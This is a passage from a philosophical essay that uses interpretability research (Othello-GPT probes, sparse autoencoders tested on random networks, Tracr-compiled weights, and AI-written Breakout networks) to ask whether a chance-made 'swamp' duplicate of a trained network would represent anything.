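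A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler pattern. The network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A much simpler probe for these categories was correct up to 99.6% of the time, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change which player owned a disc in the network's representation. Late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. Editing the represented board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it seems to use more than one method.

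These results are good evidence that training produced a usable record of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that the record acquired the function of tracking the board because it helped the network predict moves. The comparison with the untrained network can't confirm this, because training gave the network both a history and different weights. If the weights alone determined content, the experiments would have produced the same figures.

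### Random networks with readable labels

Comparisons with random networks have also shown how easily researchers can find apparent meaning. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for looking inside language models. Each is a second network that represents every pattern of the model's activity as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a long list. A typical latent might respond to legal terms. Another language model writes a description of each latent, and the description scores well if it helps predict which words will activate that latent.

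Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this tool to the Pythia family of language models and to versions of them with random weights. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. Scores were close to chance only in a control that used the trained model but replaced each word's usual code with a new random one every time the word appeared. The random versions may score so well because text already has structure that a random network largely preserves.

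The latents themselves did differ. In trained models, those in later layers responded to a wider range of words, a rough sign that they had become more abstract, while those in random models tended to respond to only one word or a few.

The study shows that a readable label is poor evidence of anything a network has learned. People tend to judge quickly from labels, as they do from Swampman's friendly greetings, and researchers can use the random control to check that judgement. The study does not show that random networks represent things in the way trained ones do. A latent in a random network may respond to "Paris" and so carry information about that word, but the network makes no sensible use of the information. On most theories of content, carrying information is not enough for representation.

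In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language models unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for readable descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the latents to edit a model's knowledge, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

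So even an edit that works may not show that researchers have found the units a model itself uses. This also applies to the two imaginary laboratories. They would get the same results from a trained model and its duplicate, and if their tools were misleading, they would make the same mistakes about both.

### Weights that nobody trained

A network can also have well-organised states without any training. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who later worked with Lettvin on the frog's eye, designed early logical networks by hand, all of them small. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that automates this work for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The compiler turns a short, human-written program into weights. It gives each variable in the program its own place in the network's activations, converts each step into a piece of the network,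 and arranges the pieces in layers.

One of Lindner and colleagues' programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An early layer in the compiled network sets a number to 1 if the current letter is "x" and to 0 otherwise, and a later layer averages these numbers. Lindner and colleagues wanted networks whose workings they already knew, so they could test whether interpretability tools give the right answer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the weights of compiled networks are readable because of how the compiler works, not because of anything the network learned.

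The number that marks an "x" carries information, and the network uses it to produce the right answer. So on a theory that ignores history, it could count as a simple representation. A teleosemanticist could count it as one too, since a programmer put it there to mark "x". Tracr shows that a network can have such states without training, but such a network still has a history, because it was designed.

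AI systems have recently begun to write weights themselves. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to build small transformers without training them. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, every run on thirteen algorithmic tasks produced a network that scored 100% on examples the agent had never seen. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's method, repeatedly replacing the larger number with the difference between them. The agents did less well with language. Their best network for judging whether a review is positive used 1,515 word patterns and a crude rule for negation, and they failed to beat a simple baseline at recognising paraphrases.

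Although training was banned, these networks' history includes a form of selection. The agent learned its score after each version and revised the weights over 30 to 50 rounds, keeping what worked and changing what didn't.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, describe a purer case. Following a report from MIT, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a network that plays Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running code or testing the network. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did just as well on mirror-image and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not recalling an old network.

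The network from the MIT report has only 815 nonzero weights. Two of its units track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls. The next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network has no connection to the bricks, so looking inside it corrects the impression a viewer would naturally have that it is aiming at them.

The method has worked best for tasks that a short program can solve. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, the networks it produced averaged about 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same design reached almost 97%. So hand-written weights can't yet substitute for the messier states of a trained language model.

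The Breakout network is probably the closest thing to a swamp creature that anyone has built. When it plays its first game, its units have no record of success, yet they already track where the ball will land and guide the paddle there. But unlike a swamp creature, it did not arise by accident. Astra designed it from the game's code after a person asked for a network that could play. A teleosemanticist can say that the units get their functions from that person's purposes. Saying that they get them from Astra's purposes would require Astra to have purposes or representations of its own, which is close to the original point of dispute about language models.

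Some cases are mixed. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes adding layers to one model that exactly reproduce the calculations of another, trained network. A teleosemanticist could treat this as an elaborate way of copying a file, in which the added layers inherit the trained network's history through the compiler.

| Network | Has organised states that guide its output | Has had training | Source of any other history |
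|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes | Engineers chose its design |
| Untrained Othello-GPT | No | No | Engineers chose its design |
| Tracr's letter-counting network | Yes | No | A programmer wrote the program |
| Astra's Breakout network | Yes | No | Astra wrote the weights at a person's request |
| Swamp LLM | Yes | No | Engineers chose its design, but chance set its weights |

Only the last network in the table has organised weights that owe nothing to training, selection or design, and it is imaginary.

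### A swamp network small enough to build

An engineer could actually make a very small swamp network. Suppose she trains a toy network with 20 weights, each either −1 or 1. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of weights. A computer could quickly draw that many sets at random, and the chance that at least one would match the trained network is about 63%. The computer could run each network once before anyone looked at the results. If one matched, it would have processed its first input with the trained network's weights and no history of selection.

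This quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. The smallest fully accurate networks that Opus 5.5 wrote for Mehta and colleagues' algorithmic tasks had a median of 166 parameters. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, there would be about 10⁵⁰ combinations. A network with 20 weights may also be too simple to represent anything on any theory, so few people would have a firm view about it.

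Building a chance-made duplicate of a trained network would not help decide between teleosemanticists and their critics. Both sides already expect the two networks to match on every measurement, so no result could count against either.
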